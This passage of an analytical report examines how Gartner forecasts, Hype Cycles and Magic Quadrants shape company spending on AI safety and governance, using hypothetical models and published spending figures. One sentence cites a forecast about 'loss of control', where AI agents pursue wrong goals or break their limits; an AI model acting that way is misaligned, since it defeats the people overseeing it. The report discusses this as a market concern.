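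Healy isn't fully convinced. MacKenzie accepts that a wrong formula wouldn't have lasted. If an algebra mistake by Black and his colleague Myron Scholes had doubled every price, buyers would have kept losing money and other traders would have profited from the error. Healy concludes that the model did well partly because it worked. He also points out that other changes, including faster computers, easier credit and the end of fixed brokers' commissions, brought the market closer to the model's assumptions at about the same time.

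AI safety spending is much less protected against bad ideas than options trading is. A trader who uses a wrong formula loses money within days, which gives them a strong reason to stop. A company that buys a useless safety product may not find out for years, because in most months nothing goes wrong whether or not the product works. So an unfounded expectation about what responsible companies buy could last much longer than an unfounded option price.

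### One forecast and 100 firms

A simple model shows how a forecast might change safety spending. Suppose there are 100 firms. Ten of them fund safety work regardless of what anyone else does. Another 30 do so if they expect at least 30 percent of firms to, and 40 more if they expect at least 40 percent. The remaining 20 never do. If every firm expects e percent of firms to fund safety work, the number that actually do is:

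$$
F(e) = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } e < 30 \\ 40 & \text{if } 30 \le e < 40 \\ 80 & \text{if } e \ge 40 \end{cases}
$$

An expectation e sustains itself when F(e) = e, meaning that the share of firms that fund safety work matches the share that firms expected. If firms expect 10 percent, 10 of the 100 firms fund it, and they have no reason to change their expectation. An expectation of 80 percent also sustains itself, so the same firms, with the same budgets and risks, can settle at either 10 or 80 percent.

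Now suppose firms expect 10 percent until an analyst forecasts 35 percent, and they all believe the forecast. The 30 firms that were waiting for 30 percent join the original 10, which makes 40. Another 40 firms join when they see those 40, for a total of 80. A forecast of 25 percent would have changed nothing, because no firm's threshold lies between 10 and 25 percent.

| Forecast | Firms at first | Firms in the end | Did it change the outcome? | Was it right? |
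|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 25% | 10 | 10 | No | No |
| 35% | 40 | 80 | Yes | No, far too low |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes |

The forecasts of 10 and 80 percent both came true, but of those two, only the 80 percent forecast changed anything. The 35 percent forecast changed as much as the 80 percent one and was badly wrong. An analyst who had written "at least 35 percent", however, could claim to have been right.

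Not everyone has to believe the forecast. If only 20 of the 30 firms with the lower threshold believe it, the total reaches 30, which is enough to bring in the other 10 and then everyone else who is willing. If only 19 believe it, the total stops at 29. Those 19 will then see that fewer firms joined than they expected and may well drop out again. The result is just as sensitive to the thresholds. If the 40 more cautious firms wanted 41 percent instead of 40, the process would stop at 40 firms.

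Nobody knows the real thresholds, so the numbers can't predict anything. The model also assumes that firms can see what other firms are doing, which is doubtful for safety work. Outsiders can see that a bank has bought a well-known product or earned a certificate, but usually not whether two of its engineers spent a month trying to make its agents misbehave.

Suppose firms count any visible purchase as safety work. Serious testing costs $300,000 a year, and a governance dashboard costs $50,000. The original 10 firms keep testing their systems because they want to know how those systems fail. The 70 firms that join later only want to keep up with the others, so they buy the dashboard.

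| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Firms funding safety work | 10 | 80 |
| Total spending | $3 million | $6.5 million |
| Firms doing serious testing | 10 | 10 |

A forecast that 80 percent of firms would fund AI safety has come true, and spending has more than doubled, but testing has not increased. The dashboards may still do some good at firms where someone reads the logs. If firms counted only published results from an outside test, the same process could increase testing, although some of the 70 firms would probably stay out because of the cost.

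### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A forecast can also prove false because of how people respond to it. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Gartner's estimates of the years until a technology reaches the plateau could have this effect, because some buyers will treat "five to ten years" as advice to wait.

Suppose a new tool for testing AI agents would reach ordinary use in eight years if nobody made a forecast. Gartner forecasts five to ten years, so cautious companies decide to wait, and the tool's makers lose early customers who would have paid for improvements and reported faults. If this delays the tool by three years, it takes 11 years, and a forecast that would have been correct is wrong because people believed it. If the tool had been only four years away, the same delay would have made it seven, which is within the forecast range. Somebody who knows only when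 the tool arrived can't tell whether or how the forecast affected it.

Waiting harms safety most when companies delay buying tools to test their AI agents but still deploy the agents. If a bank decides a testing tool is too immature to buy but launches its agents anyway, it will run them with less testing in the meantime.

A warning can be useful by helping to prevent what it predicts. If managers read Gartner's forecast of cancelled agentic AI projects and improve their risk controls, fewer projects may fail, and the forecast would then look wrong in 2028.

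A forecast that most firms will do safety work could also lead some firms to do less. Many companies rent the same AI model from a laboratory. If one of them expects 80 others to test it, that company might skip its own tests because it thinks the others will find any serious fault. The 100-firm model leaves this out because the firms in it only copy each other.

*Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes how using a financial model can undermine it. Investors who hold options often hedge, or offset their risk, by trading the underlying shares, and they use a model such as Black–Scholes to calculate how much to trade. If enough of them do this, their trades can move share prices in ways the model assumes won't happen. The paper's main example is the crash of 19 October 1987, when American share prices fell by about a fifth in a day. Some large investors were following hedging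 rules by selling as prices fell, which pushed prices down further.

### Influence or good information?

Performativity can be used to explain any outcome, because one can say that people acted on a forecast if it comes true and reacted against it if it fails. *Pomo Periscope VI* (Foss, 2006) makes this complaint about MacKenzie's theory, arguing that "counterperformativity" is a convenient label for predictions that turned out to be wrong.

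The 1987 crash shows that the complaint has some merit. MacKenzie and Bamford see the crash as a case of traders undermining a model by using it. Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, sees it as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind the model, so the model never became self-fulfilling. The crash alone can't settle this, but it would help to know whether option prices moved closer to the model as more traders adopted it. According to the CFA Institute's review *Do Economists Make Markets?*, MacKenzie reports a tighter fit after the model appeared. This supports him, but faster computers and cheaper trading could also have tightened the fit.

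Performativity explains nothing if someone invokes it only after seeing the result. It becomes testable if they say in advance who will see the forecast, what those people will do differently and in which direction the outcome will move.

The effect of a safety spending forecast is especially hard to judge, because analysts often make these forecasts by asking companies about their plans. Suppose an analyst surveys 500 companies in October, finds that they intend to spend 20 percent more on AI safety, and publishes a forecast of 20 percent growth, and a year later spending has risen by that much. The forecast may have persuaded some companies to spend more, or the analyst may only have added up budgets that managers had already drafted, in which case spending would have risen just as much without the forecast. The easiest check is to compare dates, since a forecast published in December can't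 have caused a budget that the board approved in November.

An experiment would be more convincing, and Biggs describes one by Salganik and Watts on a music website that showed users how often other people had downloaded each song. Partway through, the researchers secretly reversed the ranking, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Downloads of the "worst" songs rose and downloads of the "best" songs fell, so beliefs about popularity mattered. But over time the very best songs climbed back up, because people were also responding to the music.

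Researchers could try something similar with companies, without deceiving anyone, by using two published forecasts of safety spending that disagree. They would show the higher forecast to a random half of a group of managers and the lower one to the rest, then compare the companies' budgets a year later. If the managers who saw the higher forecast spent more, it influenced them. If both halves spent the same and one forecast was right, its author was probably well informed, or lucky. Biggs warns that such experiments tend to understate the effect of beliefs, because participants are often suspicious of what they read. A manager may also trust a forecast more when her rivals are quoting it.

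Sometimes events provide a test without an experiment. In Merton's example, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Excluded from the unions and from many other jobs, some Black workers did take jobs at companies whose employees were on strike. This virtually stopped in industries where the unions later admitted them, which suggests that the exclusion had caused the behaviour used to justify it. For analyst forecasts, a good test would be a change unrelated to the technology. For example, Gartner might drop a safety technology from a chart only because the entry has reached a three-year limit. If spending on it then falls compared with similar technologies that stayed on the chart, the chart probably had some influence.

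Without an experiment or a chance event that works like one, researchers can compare companies over time. Biggs describes studies of schools in Michigan that used teachers' expectations to predict pupils' later results, after allowing for how well the pupils were already doing. A study of companies would need each one's earlier safety budget, its existing plans, what its managers had read and when, and any new law or accident that might have changed the managers' minds. It should also record testing separately from other safety spending. Otherwise it could find that a forecast had a large effect on AI safety when the forecast had only led companies to buy dashboards.

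## How do analyst firms turn AI risk into a market?

A bank can budget more easily for a product with a name, a price and several competing suppliers than for the possibility that its AI agents will refund the wrong people. Analyst firms provide the name and compare the suppliers. In June 2026 Gartner published its first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, a category it had added to its AI chart only the year before. These platforms resemble the governance dashboard that the hypothetical bank considered buying. The best evidence on how analysts create such categories comes from research on ordinary business software, so applying it to AI risk takes some inference.

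### Fieldwork among the analysts

Pollock and Williams (2026), in *After Hype*, argue that hype has become an organised business with its own professionals. Pollock explains how they got access in the book's appendix, *Research Design and Methods*. Analysts refused to let outsiders watch their meetings with vendors, so Pollock approached the vendors' analyst relations staff instead. He introduced himself at the Christmas event of their association, the Institute of Industry Analyst Relations.

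Between 2009 and 2019 the researchers spent about 800 hours at the institute's events, and in 2019 they spent four weeks inside an analyst relations agency. By 2024 they had also done more than 140 interviews. About 60 were with analysts (at least 26 with current or former Gartner staff), 64 with analyst relations experts and consultants, and 35 with start-ups.

Pollock mentions interviews with analysts' clients but doesn't say how many. The book is therefore much stronger on how analysts make a chart than on what a bank does after reading one. The access also created a risk of bias. Pollock won a seat on the institute's board, wrote papers with its members and helped run its awards for the best analysts. Someone that close to analyst relations staff could easily come to share their view that rankings are contests which skilful vendors win. Most of the observation predates the generative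 AI boom.

### Haggling over the dots

Each dot on a Hype Cycle chart belongs to an analyst. A chart usually has three or four named authors, who have to collect the dots' positions from dozens of colleagues. One analyst compared this to herding cats. Another said that he would own four or five dots on a chart of 25, and that he defended their positions on conference calls, mostly with anecdotes from users and vendors. He estimated that 50 or 60 analysts argue over a chart, and 400 over the biggest.

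Analysts admit that they tend to overestimate how far their own subject has advanced, and that newer colleagues feel they should move every dot every year. Arguing with a sceptical colleague can prevent both errors. But 60 analysts who hear from the same vendors and read the same press can all make the same mistake, and none has a measurement that would settle the question.

The three-year limit was also meant to make room for other technologies, because some had stayed on the charts for so long that analysts called them "perennial favourites". Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) lists three entries that left the chart that year for reasons that don't imply the technology failed. Gartner folded one into a broader entry, judged another more relevant to a different chart, and dropped the third for "lack of hype".

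The analyst who told the researchers that dots never move backwards also said that when a dot is too far forward, analysts leave it there and let the market catch up. Gartner broke this rule in 2024, when it openly wrote that cloud AI services had "regressed", partly because vendors and users had run into problems with capacity, reliability and changing costs. But if analysts usually follow the rule, a buyer who sees a dot in the same place two years running can't tell whether progress was slow or the first placement was wrong.

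### When does a risk become a category?

An analyst begins by naming a group of products and deciding what belongs in it, so the firm can estimate the group's revenue and growth. Vendors then get in touch, and one analyst said the phone doesn't stop ringing after a report on a new, fast-growing sector. The analyst next chooses criteria for comparing the vendors, perhaps five main ones and 25 in all. The criteria are partly meant to spread the vendors out, because a ranking that puts everyone in the middle doesn't help anyone choose.

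The ranking also has to be readable as a chart, and with too many vendors the dots overlap. The analysts whom the researchers interviewed wanted roughly 15 to 25 vendors on a Magic Quadrant, 10 to 12 on a Forrester Wave and 10 to 15 on an IDC MarketScape. One analyst who had too many vendors for a Wave decided to split the category into small and large customers, but he was struggling because vendors didn't divide neatly that way. A Gartner analyst explained that when only about five vendors are left, clients can compare them without help and stop calling, so Gartner drops the category.

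Analyst firms choose which markets to rank partly by what their clients ask about. In the early 2000s, Gartner had a single category for suites of customer relationship software. Clients kept asking about narrower tools, such as software for running marketing campaigns, so Gartner replaced that category with 16 rankings for the applications clients asked about most. It also tracked 48 small markets without ranking them, and began ranking a market once it had about 20 vendors.

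Because analyst firms sell purchasing advice, it makes sense for them to rank AI risk products only when enough vendors sell them and enough clients ask which to buy. Neither condition depends on how much harm the products prevent. For example, a method that stops half of all wrongful refunds would go unranked if companies carried it out with their own staff, because no vendors would be selling it.

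Categories also change quickly. Many Magic Quadrants last only about two years before Gartner withdraws or reorganises them. One analyst attributed some of this turnover to analysts' commercial incentive to keep naming things, which leads them to rename things once everything has a name. But clients limit this incentive by ignoring names they don't find useful.

### How vendors work on a ranking

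Vendors try to influence these decisions from the start. Their analyst relations staff find out which analyst leads a ranking, take that person out for a meal, and ask what the next edition will cover and when it will appear. One agency advises clients to press hardest in the "off-season", between the release of one edition and the start of work on the next, because the analyst hasn't yet fixed the criteria. Some vendors also pass on unflattering information about their rivals, since a vendor that can't improve its own position may still gain if a competitor drops in the ranking.

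One analyst relations expert went further when his employer led one ranking but remained near the bottom of a neighbouring one, despite heavy spending on research. He gathered evidence that customers now wanted products covering both areas and took it to the analyst. In 2016 the analyst firm replaced the two rankings with a combined one, which his employer then led for three years.

Analysts know this happens. One said vendors were manipulating him "to some degree", but analysts tolerate it because vendors can tell them about products and plans that aren't public yet.

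Many of these stories come from people who make a living by influencing analysts and so have good reason to remember their successes. The combined ranking may also have described the market better than the two old ones. Still, analysts and vendors agree that a ranking is easiest to influence in its first year or two, before both sides have settled what it measures.

Gartner's first ranking of AI governance platforms put IBM top. In *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, Ashoori and Byrd (2026), who work for IBM, call the ranking a defining moment for a category "still taking shape" and say that IBM is well placed to help define the future of AI governance.

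### From AI TRiSM to a ranked market

Gartner's older label for this area is AI TRiSM (AI trust, risk and security management). Gartner was promoting it by October 2022, when it listed it among the top technology trends for 2023. The entry on the 2024 AI chart includes fairness, reliability, data protection, monitoring and resistance to attack. Gartner placed it at the peak, rated its benefit "high" and expected mainstream adoption in two to five years.

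Gartner also estimated that 5 to 20 percent of the target audience had adopted AI TRiSM. That fits poorly with Linden and Fenn's older account of the hype cycle, in which adoption is often well under 5 percent even at the start of the slope, two stages after the peak. The label may be so broad that almost any security measure counts as adopting some of it. Gartner argues for buying by saying that organisations that don't manage AI risk consistently are "exponentially inclined" to suffer bad outcomes, but it gives no figures.

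Gartner (2025) put AI TRiSM at the peak again. The same chart added an entry for AI governance platforms, according to Spotlight AR's *Key Findings from the Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence 2025* (2025). Unlike AI TRiSM, which is a framework of practices and tools, a governance platform is a product a company can buy, and vendors soon advertised their place in the new category. Monitaur's *AI Governance Across Industries and Business Functions in 2025* reports that Gartner named the company as an example vendor in 14 charts that year, including ones for banking, local government, schools and defence.

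Gartner often repeats an entry across several charts, so appearing on fourteen doesn't necessarily show wide agreement. *Gartner Hype Cycles 2026* (Das Sarma, 2026) examines ten of Gartner's charts and finds the same new entry in six of them. Das Sarma heads analyst relations at a data software vendor, so reading Gartner's research is part of his job.

In February 2026 Gartner interviewed its own analyst Lauren Kornutick for *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026). The introduction says that regulation is turning these platforms from a "nice-to-have" into a necessity, and forecasts that spending on AI governance will roughly double by 2030. Kornutick was the first-named author of the Magic Quadrant in June, and co-authored Gartner's first AI governance chart in July. Analysts normally specialise, but a manager who sees the forecast, the ranking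 and the chart within six months may take them for three separate opinions, although she worked on all three.

Gartner presents its products as steps in a purchase: a Hype Cycle report to gauge trends, a Magic Quadrant to compare vendors, and a review of the vendor's proposal to keep costs down. By June 2026 a company could follow these steps to buy AI governance software.

The Magic Quadrant ranks 13 vendors, slightly fewer than the analyst's ideal of 15 to 25. According to OneTrust's *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026 Report*, IBM is highest among the leaders, followed by ServiceNow and a smaller company, Truyo. Holistic AI is the only challenger, OneTrust and four others are "visionaries", and SAP is one of four "niche players".

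How Gartner defines the category affects what a good score means. Trustible (2026), a vendor that received an honourable mention, reports that Gartner defines these platforms as tools for making sure that organisations comply with their responsible AI policies. Such a platform could prevent real harm if a bank's policy requires a test before every launch, but it will only make sure that someone fills in a form if that is all the policy requires.

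Forrester and IDC also rank this software. Forrester calls the category "AI governance solutions", and IDC has used "unified AI governance platforms". Coverage by all three firms is some evidence of demand from buyers, but the firms also compete, and none wants to be the last to cover a growing market.

Gartner has since published its first Magic Quadrant for a neighbouring category, AI agent management platforms, less than five months after the one for governance platforms, and named IBM a Leader (Livingston and Ashoori, 2026, *IBM named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™*). It could next rank tools for "AI observability", which look for plausible but wrong outputs that ordinary monitoring misses. Gartner calls these tools one of the most consequential developments on its 2026 AI chart but says their market is still immature and fragmented.

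### Two AI governance charts in 17 days

Gartner published its first Hype Cycle for AI Governance on 21 July 2026, with 32 entries. Software Strategies Blog's *34% of enterprises govern AI with policies they only partly follow* names 18 of them and gives Gartner's estimates of the time to mainstream adoption for these:

| Years to mainstream adoption | Entries |
|---|---|
| Under two | Responsible AI, AI guardrails, data access governance, digital ethics, ontologies |
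| Two to five | AI TRiSM, agentic AI governance, AI agent identity, zero-trust data governance, third-party risk management |
| Five to ten | AI cybersecurity governance |

Guardrails are filters that block unwanted inputs or outputs. Ontologies are formal descriptions of what a company's terms mean and how they relate. The under-two-years row is complete, but the other two rows may not be.

Estimates from June 2024 and July 2026 both put AI TRiSM two to five years from mainstream adoption. Both can be right only if it becomes mainstream between July 2028 and June 2029.

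The estimates for responsible AI and digital ethics are harder to test because adoption is harder to define. A company has adopted a guardrail when the filter is running, but no single event marks the adoption of digital ethics. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner's own survey found that 34 percent of organisations had well-defined AI governance policies but followed them only partly. An analyst could count those organisations as having adopted responsible AI or as having failed to.

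The chart also includes mechanistic interpretability, research into how the calculations inside a neural network produce its answers. Software Strategies Blog lists it among the security entries without giving a number of years. It is an unusual recommendation for corporate buyers, because a bank that rents a model from a laboratory usually can't look inside it and can only ask whether the laboratory has. Its inclusion shows that a Hype Cycle chart can cover work that no Magic Quadrant would, since a Hype Cycle entry doesn't need a dozen competing vendors.

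Readers can turn almost any position on the chart into a reason to spend. Software Strategies Blog advises heads of security to start by funding the five entries less than two years from mainstream use, but an entry's closeness to mainstream use is a poor guide to how much risk it removes. The blog also advises treating AI cybersecurity governance as a requirement today, although Gartner rated it as only moderately beneficial and five to ten years away.

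On 7 August, 17 days after the first chart, Gartner published another, the Hype Cycle for AI Governance Technologies. Like the first, it covers AI TRiSM. It puts "AI runtime defense", software that watches an AI system for attacks and odd behaviour while it runs, at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. NeuralTrust (2026), which sells such software and appears as an example vendor, tells customers that the peak is "not a warning sign", although the analysts who make the charts mean it as one.

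Gartner's example vendors show the market dividing. In 2024 Gartner listed Lasso Security, TrojAI and ModelOp under AI TRiSM. By 2026 Lasso and TrojAI were examples of AI runtime defense, and ModelOp was in the Magic Quadrant for governance platforms. Some of this split probably reflects real differences, because blocking an attack and keeping an inventory of AI systems are different jobs. The split also follows the pattern in customer relationship software, where many narrow categories that were easier to shop for replaced one broad category.

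Tying a budget to a label can put the budget at risk when the label changes. Das Sarma cites "augmented data management", which had Gartner's highest benefit rating in two 2026 charts, although one of them also marked it as obsolete before the plateau. He expects companies to keep needing what it does, but warns that a funding request written around the name will disappear with the name. A bank can avoid this by describing the work in its request, for example "test whether the agents refund the wrong people".

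### The 25 percent prediction

Gartner published its first AI governance chart with a prediction that by 2029, companies with AI governance will outperform competitors without it by 25 percent in AI adoption, a claim likely to appeal to executives. Software Strategies Blog quotes the prediction as a point to raise with the board but gives no method, baseline or definition of adoption, and Gartner sells the full report only to clients.

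The prediction is about adoption, not accidents, wrongful refunds or profit. A company could be ahead of its rivals in AI adoption and still have more AI accidents than they do.

"Adoption" could mean the number of AI systems in use, the share of employees who use them, or the share of projects that get past a trial. The 25 percent is also ambiguous. If 40 percent of employees use AI at companies without governance, the share at companies with it would be 50 percent if the lead is 25 percent, or 65 percent if it is 25 percentage points. "Having AI governance" could mean anything from a written policy to a team that can stop a launch.

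Even with those terms settled, the comparison wouldn't show that governance causes adoption. Large companies tend to have more AI systems and also more compliance staff. Suppose there are 90 large companies with 20 AI systems each and 90 small ones with 10 each, and that governance has no effect on either:

| | With governance | Without governance |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies (20 systems each) | 60 | 30 |
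| Small companies (10 systems each) | 30 | 60 |
| Total companies | 90 | 90 |
| Total AI systems | 1,500 | 1,200 |

The 90 companies with governance have 25 percent more AI systems than the 90 without, so the prediction comes true. But a small company that bought a governance platform would gain nothing. Causation could also run the other way, if companies start governing AI only when they have a lot of it.

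The prediction is plausible because a bank with a clear approval process may launch agents faster than one whose lawyers argue about each case from the beginning, and may earn more trust from customers. Testing it would require following companies of similar size and AI use to see whether those that introduced governance then adopted more AI. Until Gartner publishes such a study, the 25 percent figure is an analyst's guess. It may help a head of safety persuade a board that cares about growth, but the board could then reasonably judge her team by how many AI systems the bank launches.

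The August chart includes a prediction more closely related to safety. According to NeuralTrust, Gartner expects "loss of control", where AI agents pursue the wrong goals or break their limits, to be the top concern of 40 percent of America's 1,000 largest companies by 2028. NeuralTrust wrongly calls this share a majority. A survey could check this prediction, though it would measure companies' concern rather than actual incidents.

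### Who pays for the rankings?

Gartner earns far more from buyers than from vendors, and buyers could leave if it became known for selling places in its rankings. This is its best defence against the charge that it favours vendors who pay it. The analysts in the fieldwork mostly described themselves as working for buyers, and said that categories invented to please vendors fail.

Two vendors have sued Gartner over its rankings. ZL Technologies, which sells software for archiving email, sued in 2009 after Gartner ranked it as a niche player in its Magic Quadrant. ZL argued that the Magic Quadrant favoured big companies with big sales operations over better products. A federal court in California dismissed the case, ruling that the ranking was opinion, and an appeal court agreed in 2011. NetScout, which sells tools for monitoring computer networks, sued in Connecticut in 2014 and accused Gartner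 of rewarding vendors who paid for its services. The state's supreme court ruled for Gartner in 2020, also treating the rankings as protected opinion.

These rulings protect Gartner's right to publish its judgements, but don't show that the judgements are sound. ZL lost before any trial could examine how Gartner arrived at its ranking. A better test of favouritism would be to compare similar vendors before and after some became paying clients, and check whether the clients rose faster in the rankings. Nobody outside Gartner can easily do that, because the client list isn't public.

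Gartner also states in its disclaimer that its research consists of opinions and that it doesn't endorse any vendor. Trustible reproduces this disclaimer at the bottom of a press release about its honourable mention from Gartner. The company announced the mention twice, first in June with a headline saying that Gartner had "recognized" it, and again five weeks later with "mentioned" in the headline (Trustible, 2026). LatticeFlow AI (2026), which promises customers "verifiable evidence" on AI risk, also advertised Gartner's recognition, although it isn't among the 13 ranked vendors.

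According to Pollock and Williams, a vendor pays several thousand pounds for reprints of a ranking. Truyo offers Gartner's AI governance ranking free on its website, and IBM offers it to anyone who fills in a form on its page *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026*. Gartner's 2024 AI chart is available on a VMware-branded page, below an advertisement for VMware's AI product.

A reprint contains the same criticisms as the original, but a vendor has little reason to pay for a report that makes it look bad, or for one that advises companies to hire more testers. A manager who doesn't subscribe to Gartner will therefore mostly see rankings of products that did well, in categories that Gartner has decided to rank.

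Vendors can also respond to research before or after it appears. Gartner's *Corrections 2026* (2026), a public log, records that on 15 June Gartner republished a note titled "ServiceNow AI Control Tower Will Not End Agentic AI Sprawl" following "additional review from the vendor". The Magic Quadrant that named ServiceNow a leader is dated the next day. The timing is probably a coincidence, since a ranking takes months to prepare, and the note kept its unflattering title. Gartner deserves credit for publishing the log, but the log doesn't show what changed in the note, so outsiders can't tell whether ServiceNow corrected a mistake or softened a criticism.

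Gartner benefits when companies treat AI risk as something to manage by buying software, because it helps them choose software. This conflict of interest may matter more for AI safety than favouritism towards particular vendors, and it would exist even if Gartner ranked all 13 fairly. It can affect analysts' work without any dishonesty, because they answer the questions clients ask, and clients call Gartner when they want to buy something.

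### Safety work that has no category

Gartner's written advice is broader than its rankings. The 2024 entry on AI TRiSM makes nine recommendations to users, only two of which are plainly about buying tools. The others include setting up a responsible team, writing acceptable-use policies specific enough to enforce, demanding proof of good behaviour from vendors, and constantly testing all the AI the organisation uses. Most of this requires staff time. But the entry ends by naming eight vendors, and a busy manager can act on that list more easily than on the advice to keep testing.

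The obstacles that Gartner's analysts describe are also mostly about people. Das Sarma used keywords to classify the obstacles in 314 entries across his ten charts. He found an organisational barrier, such as unclear ownership or missing skills, in 65 percent of entries before the peak and 79 percent after it. A broader definition raised the figures to 77 and 91 percent, with the same 14-point gap. Keyword counts are crude, and he is arguing for clearer ownership of the data that AI agents rely on, which his employer's products help to manage. Even so, software alone seems unlikely to fix problems that analysts so often blame on unclear responsibility.

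Some safety work is close to being a product category. NeuralTrust, for example, sells a tool that automatically attacks an AI application before launch to find its weaknesses. Companies can buy and compare such tools, so analysts can rank them. The tools work best on known kinds of attack. An employee who has handled disputed payments for ten years may think of a fraud that isn't in a tool's library, but analysts have no Magic Quadrant for comparing that kind of expertise.

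The work most likely to be missed is the kind that companies do for themselves or that only a few suppliers offer:

- writing tests based on a company's own past mistakes
- reviewing a sample of an AI system's decisions by hand
- giving somebody the authority to delay a launch
- investigating near misses and telling other companies about them
- hiring one of a small number of specialists to test a system in depth

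Laboratories' work on training models to behave as intended is missing for a different reason. Their customers don't buy it separately, and any benefit they get from it comes with the model.

Companies may still do work that has no analyst category. They employed software testers long before anyone ranked testing tools, and a regulator can require an audit whether or not Gartner covers auditors. Naming a category can also help the people who do the work. A safety engineer who has failed for two years to get money for monitoring may succeed when her chief information officer reads about AI observability. Some of the missing work may get its own category if enough firms start selling it.

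Until then, people who want to do this work have to make the case for it without a ranking or a market forecast. At the hypothetical bank, supporters of the dashboard can show the board a Magic Quadrant with 13 vendors, while those who want to hire four reviewers have only the bank's own records of which refunds went wrong and what they cost.

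## How much do companies spend on AI safety?

There is no reliable total. Gartner forecasts sales of certain kinds of software, McKinsey has asked about 500 organisations what they expect to spend, and the British government has estimated the size of the country's AI assurance market. Each counts different things, and none reports testing separately. Gartner expects companies worldwide to spend $2.8 billion in 2026 on software that protects AI systems. The full cost of safety work is probably much higher, because employees do much of it.

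### $492 million or $275 million?

In February 2026, Gartner forecast that companies would spend $492 million on AI governance that year. In August, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI governance platforms at $275 million for the same year. The two figures probably cover different products, so the 44 percent difference may not mean that Gartner cut its forecast. The August announcement doesn't mention the earlier number, so outsiders can only infer why the two differ.

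One clue is that the February announcement on Gartner's website refers to "AI governance", while two news sites that reported it, IT-Online and Rocking Robots (Werner, *Gartner: ‘$1 Billion AI Governance Market as Global Regulations Expand’*), wrote "AI data governance". They may have worked from a version that Gartner later edited. The extra word matters because AI data governance is a separate line in Gartner's forecasts. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner 4Q25* (2026) lists it as one of four parts of the market for AI data, alongside, for example, software that generates artificial data. AI data governance covers the quality of the data that goes into AI, while a governance platform keeps track of the AI systems themselves.

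The numbers only partly support this explanation. AI data governance made up 11 percent of the AI data market in 2024, and Gartner expected its share to be 13 percent in 2029. In January Gartner (2026) forecast $3.1 billion for the whole AI data market in 2026, so a share in that range would be worth $340 million to $400 million, which matches neither $492 million nor $275 million. Gartner also expected AI data governance to reach $1.9 billion by 2029, so the February forecast of "more than $1 billion by 2030" would be an odd way to describe the same market.

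The growth rates are better evidence that the scope changed. Growth from $492 million to $1 billion in four years is about 19 percent a year, but in August Gartner expected spending on governance platforms to grow by 68 percent in 2027 alone. The total for "securing AI", the wider category that contains these platforms, also barely moved. Gartner already had it at $2.8 billion in February, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner's $5.95 trillion AI forecast* (2026). If Gartner had cut its estimate for the platforms by $217 million, it would have had to add about as much to the rest of the category. That could have happened, but a difference in scope is the simpler explanation. Either way, the two figures don't show that the market shrank.

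### What the $2.8 billion buys

Gartner's category of securing AI covers tools that protect AI models, AI applications and employees' use of AI. It leaves out security products that merely use AI, as Tarre (2026), in *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027*, explains. The August forecast divides it as follows:

| Segment | 2026 ($ million) | 2027 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 |
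| AI usage control | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

Usage control limits which AI tools employees can use and what data they can put into them. A gateway is a checkpoint between a company's software and the AI models it uses. Gartner calls application security the largest category, but "other" is more than twice as big. The announcement doesn't describe "other", which makes up almost half of the best-known estimate of this market, so readers can't tell what it covers without paying for the full report.

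The four segments that Gartner does name are software, mostly controls. If a bank pays an outside specialist to try to make its agents refund the wrong people, the fee doesn't clearly belong in any of those segments, and the salaries of employees who check refunds certainly don't.

### A tenth of a percent or four percent?

Whether the $2.8 billion in safety spending looks tiny or respectable depends on what it is compared with. In January, Gartner forecast total AI spending of $2.53 trillion in 2026, which would make safety's share 0.11 percent. Its latest forecast, from November, is $2.75 trillion, according to a table in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), which lowers the share to 0.10 percent. Safety spending is equivalent to 4.4 percent of spending on AI models and platforms, which Gartner (2026) forecast in July at $64 billion.

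| Gartner's forecast for 2026 | Amount | Securing AI relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| All AI spending | $2,746 billion | 0.10% |
| AI software | $458 billion | 0.6% |
| Information security | $247.5 billion | 1.1% |
| AI models and platforms | $64 billion | 4.4% |
| AI agents and assistants | $30 billion | 9.5% |

Total AI spending is a poor baseline for safety spending. Infrastructure, such as servers and chips, accounts for 57 percent of it. Gartner warns its clients that the total covers every stage of production, so it includes the price of a chip twice, once when the chip maker sells it and again as part of a finished server. The total also includes consumer purchases of phones and PCs that can run AI. A bank that rents a model to handle disputed payments buys hardly any of this.

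The $64 billion, which also appears in the November table, is closer to what companies pay to use or build AI directly. But it leaves out AI that comes inside other software. John-David Lovelock, a Gartner analyst, said in January that companies would mostly get AI this way in 2026, from suppliers they already had, because AI was in the Trough of Disillusionment. He forecast 44 percent growth in AI spending in the same announcement, so the trough didn't mean falling budgets. The models and platforms market also doesn't include securing AI, so the 4.4 percent compares the sizes of two markets and isn't the share of an AI budget that goes to safety.

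Safety's share of AI spending can also shrink without any cuts to safety budgets. Between January and November, Gartner raised its forecast of total AI spending in 2026 by $218 billion, about 77 times the market for securing AI. Nearly all of the increase was for infrastructure. Gartner attributes the continuing rise to demand for computing to train and run models, and says demand for running them grew faster than it had anticipated. A company that tied its safety budget to "0.1 percent of AI spending" would have had to raise it simply because cloud providers were buying more servers.

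In May, Gartner (2026) raised the total by $68 billion but kept its forecast for AI cybersecurity, the larger category that contains securing AI, at $51,347 million, the same as in January. Software Strategies Blog treats this as a sign of Gartner's conviction. It could equally mean that Gartner's analysts hadn't revisited the number.

### Security tools that count as AI

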